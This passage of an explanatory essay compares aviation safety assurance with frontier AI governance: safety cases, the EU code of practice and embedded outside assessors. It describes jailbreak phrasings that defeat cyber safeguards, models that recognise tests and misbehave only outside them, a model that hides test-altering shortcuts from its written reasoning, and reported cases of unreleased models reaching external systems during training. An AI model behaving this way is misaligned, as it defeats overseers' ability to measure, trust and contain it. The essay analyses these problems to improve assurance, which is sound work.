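| Independent assessment | Transfers | Assessors need access, skill and authority, but not a single stated function |

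The parts of these regimes that an assessor uses to judge how much testing is enough do not carry over to the public assistant. Its declared domain would be close to "any text", so every input would lie inside it and an onboard monitor for it would have nothing to reject.

Scale adds to the problem. If a developer samples a million real conversations at random and finds no serious harm, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than three conversations in a million are seriously harmful. A service with a billion conversations a week could still have up to 3,000 seriously harmful ones. Reviewers also have to recognise the harm, and plausible but wrong medical advice from a chatbot is much harder to recognise than a car hitting someone.

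Indicators have a similar limitation for chatbots, because the developer's logs may not record the harm. A robotaxi's sensors record its collisions, but a chatbot's logs may show that it wrote a polite letter from a bank without showing that a fraudster sent it. Indicators work better inside an AI company. For a claim such as "no model in training can reach the internet", the threshold is obviously zero breaches, and the company controls the network where a breach would show up.

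### Deliberate misuse

Aviation failure rates describe events that nobody is trying to cause, but a general-purpose model also has to withstand people who are looking for its failures. Suppose one phrasing in 10 million defeats the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. A million random test prompts would have only about a 10% chance of including such a phrasing. An attacker may need far fewer attempts, because they can learn from each refusal and improve the next prompt. Once someone publishes a phrasing that works, every attacker can use it, and the average failure rate no longer measures the danger.

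EASA handles attacks through its information security objectives, and testers can try adversarial inputs under LM-13. Both help with attacks that make a component fail at its function, but a general-purpose model may be dangerous because it does what the user asked.

AI companies match their precautions to a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating calls for stronger safeguards before release.

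A capability rating resembles a DAL in that a worse possible outcome demands more work. But a DAL applies to a function in a particular aircraft, and the manufacturer can lower it by giving the function less authority, whereas a capability rating applies to the model in every product that uses it. Capability ratings also have no equivalent of aviation's rate of one in a billion hours. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. This definition sets a severity threshold but doesn't specify how unlikely the event must be.

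### Models that behave differently under test

A language model may be able to detect an evaluation from the wording of a task, and may then behave differently, whereas a runway detector cannot respond to the fact that an image comes from a test set.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests as tests and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it does not identify as tests. In 10,000 tests, it would misbehave about ten times, so the testers would report a rate of 0.1% when the rate in service is 1%. Running a million tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Every statistical claim in learning assurance assumes that test inputs resemble real ones, and here they must be similar enough that the model cannot tell them apart.

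Developers can build tests from recorded real work, which are harder for the model to recognise as tests, and monitor the model after release. They can also read the reasoning many models write out before answering, though this evidence depends on how the developers trained the model.

Suppose a team penalises a model for taking shortcuts, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes, and mistakenly applies the penalty to its written reasoning too. The model can then avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts. If it took 100 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks both before and after the penalty was introduced, but mentioned 90 of them before and only 30 after, anyone who judged it by its reasoning would think shortcuts had fallen by two thirds when its behaviour had not improved. The reasoning would also have become a worse guide to its behaviour.

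Training records can expose this kind of defect. Under LM-02, a developer sets out in advance what training should reward and penalise, and under CM-01 the developer would keep the actual settings under version control. An assessor who compared the two could see that the penalty covered text it should not have. The records would also show which later models started from the affected run. Process evidence is worth more here than it was for the runway detector, because the training process can damage the test evidence itself. But an assessor who did not know that penalising written reasoning is harmful could find the setting in the records and see nothing wrong with it.

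### A new release every few weeks

Configuration control identifies which model is being discussed, but it does not make evidence from old weights apply to new ones. EASA has the applicant repeat the three final checks even when an approved model only moves to a new onboard computer. A supplier's replacement model is a much larger change, since its data, architecture and training may all be new.

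The manufacturer of the manual assistant can freeze one version for years if it holds its own copy, but it then has to accept that version's known weaknesses. A company that releases a new public model every six weeks is less able to freeze a version. If a thorough outside assessment takes three months, two newer models will be in use before the results arrive.

Blockport reports that OpenAI reassesses its models at least every six months under the EU rules. With a release every six weeks, four models could appear between two reassessments. The company would therefore also need to attach evidence to each release and state which results it carried over from an earlier model. Aviation rules allow this, but only after an analysis of what changed.

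### What AI companies have borrowed

AI companies have taken up the safety case more readily than the W-shaped process. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sketched how such an argument might work. Training and oversight should produce a model with acceptable aims, and monitoring and access control should limit the harm if that fails. This is similar to aviation's use of a monitor around a network. Both approaches are weak if the monitor is another network that fails on the same inputs.

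Companies had already begun publishing policies on severe risks in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such policies, although twenty had promised them. It describes plans for testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights, adding safeguards and holding the company accountable. These policies are company rules about when to act, whereas a safety case is an argument that a particular system is safe.

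Safety cases became more urgent in 2026, when models caused problems before release. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

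By November the company had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its public release. It also reports a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

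These measures cover training, a stage that UL 4600 largely omits. Extending the safety case to the training run is sensible because a half-trained agent with network access can do damage during training, whereas a half-trained perception network cannot hurt anyone until it is installed in a car. An assessor can easily test the 35-second limit, but whether it is short enough depends on how much harm a model could do in that time.

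### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Its code of practice for these models is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance, much as following DO-178C is in aviation. Under the code's safety chapter, a provider writes a framework for managing severe risks and a report on each model. In the report, the provider has to justify accepting the remaining risk and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

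The second requirement is close to UL 4600's idea of evidence that can falsify a claim. It is weaker because a provider can describe the falsifying condition in general terms, while a UL 4600 safety performance indicator needs a metric and a threshold.

Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to assign four responsibilities, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026): overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. The people assigned must have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and providers must promote a healthy risk culture. The report notes that these measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into a checklist.

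The nearest equivalent is EASA's approval of design organisations, which requires a company to separate those who produce evidence from those who check it. Boeing's experience with the 737 MAX is a good reason to want both the separation and the culture. But it is easier to confirm with a checklist that a company has appointed a risk owner than that the risk owner has ever delayed a release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies these duties alongside a California law on frontier AI. It covers models released to the public and, in some cases, models used only inside the company, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. ISO 42001, one of the standards that informed the framework, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. A company can meet that standard without arguing that any particular model is safe, so it cannot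 replace a safety case.

### Outside assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI began to bring in outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors who work on site. They are to evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems, which is a more technical task than the audit UL 4600 requires. An assessor who tries to get past a monitoring system can find a gap that the company's documents do not mention. Although OpenAI chose the assessors itself, the protocols rightly cover disputes, conflicts of interest, waiting periods and publication, because an assessor who hopes to work for the company later has a reason to be lenient.

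Public bodies may eventually set the rules for outside evaluation of general-purpose AI. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the EU, held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises the workshop. OpenAI supports two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

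| | UL 4600 | OpenAI's safety cases | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One product in a stated environment | Frontier training runs and each step towards release | A model with systemic risk |
| Main document | One safety case for the whole product | Safety documentation, ideally a full safety case | A company framework and a report on each model |
| Evidence after release | Indicators tied to claims | Monitoring and incident investigations | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents |
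| Outside check | An independent assessor, possibly an employee | Assessors the company selects | External evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office |

### Do the borrowed forms add safety?

Supporters can argue that a written claim gives outsiders something definite to attack, which a general promise to be careful does not. Writing the claim can also help the company, because a team that has to show it monitors every training run must first list the runs, and may find one that nobody was monitoring. A lack of precise failure rates is not a reason to wait, since UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk and carmakers still find it useful to write down why they think a car is safe.

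Sceptics reply that safety cases earned their reputation in industries with other protections, such as slow design changes and thorough accident investigation. A company that releases models every few weeks and competes to be first has few such protections. It may also decide to release a model before writing the safety case, much as the team behind the Nimrod's safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Some of the criticism comes from safety engineers at the University of York, long a centre of research on safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI.

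The companies' arguments also differ from those that a product manufacturer needs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* deals with the developers of models and leaves out the firms that build products on them. Even a convincing argument from a laboratory that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon is no evidence that the model will find the right paragraph about a hydraulic failure. The aircraft manufacturer has to establish that separately, usually without the training records that would help.

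The sceptics are right about broad claims, because nobody yet knows how to show that a general model will behave well in every use, and putting the claim in a diagram does not change that. The supporters have the better argument on narrow claims about safeguards, because an outsider can check whether monitoring covers every training run, whether a halt order works within 35 seconds, and whether a penalty was applied to the model's written reasoning. A company that lets outsiders check such claims, and stops work when one proves false, gets a safety benefit from borrowing the format. If outsiders cannot see the evidence and no result would delay a release, the document mostly records a decision the company had already made.
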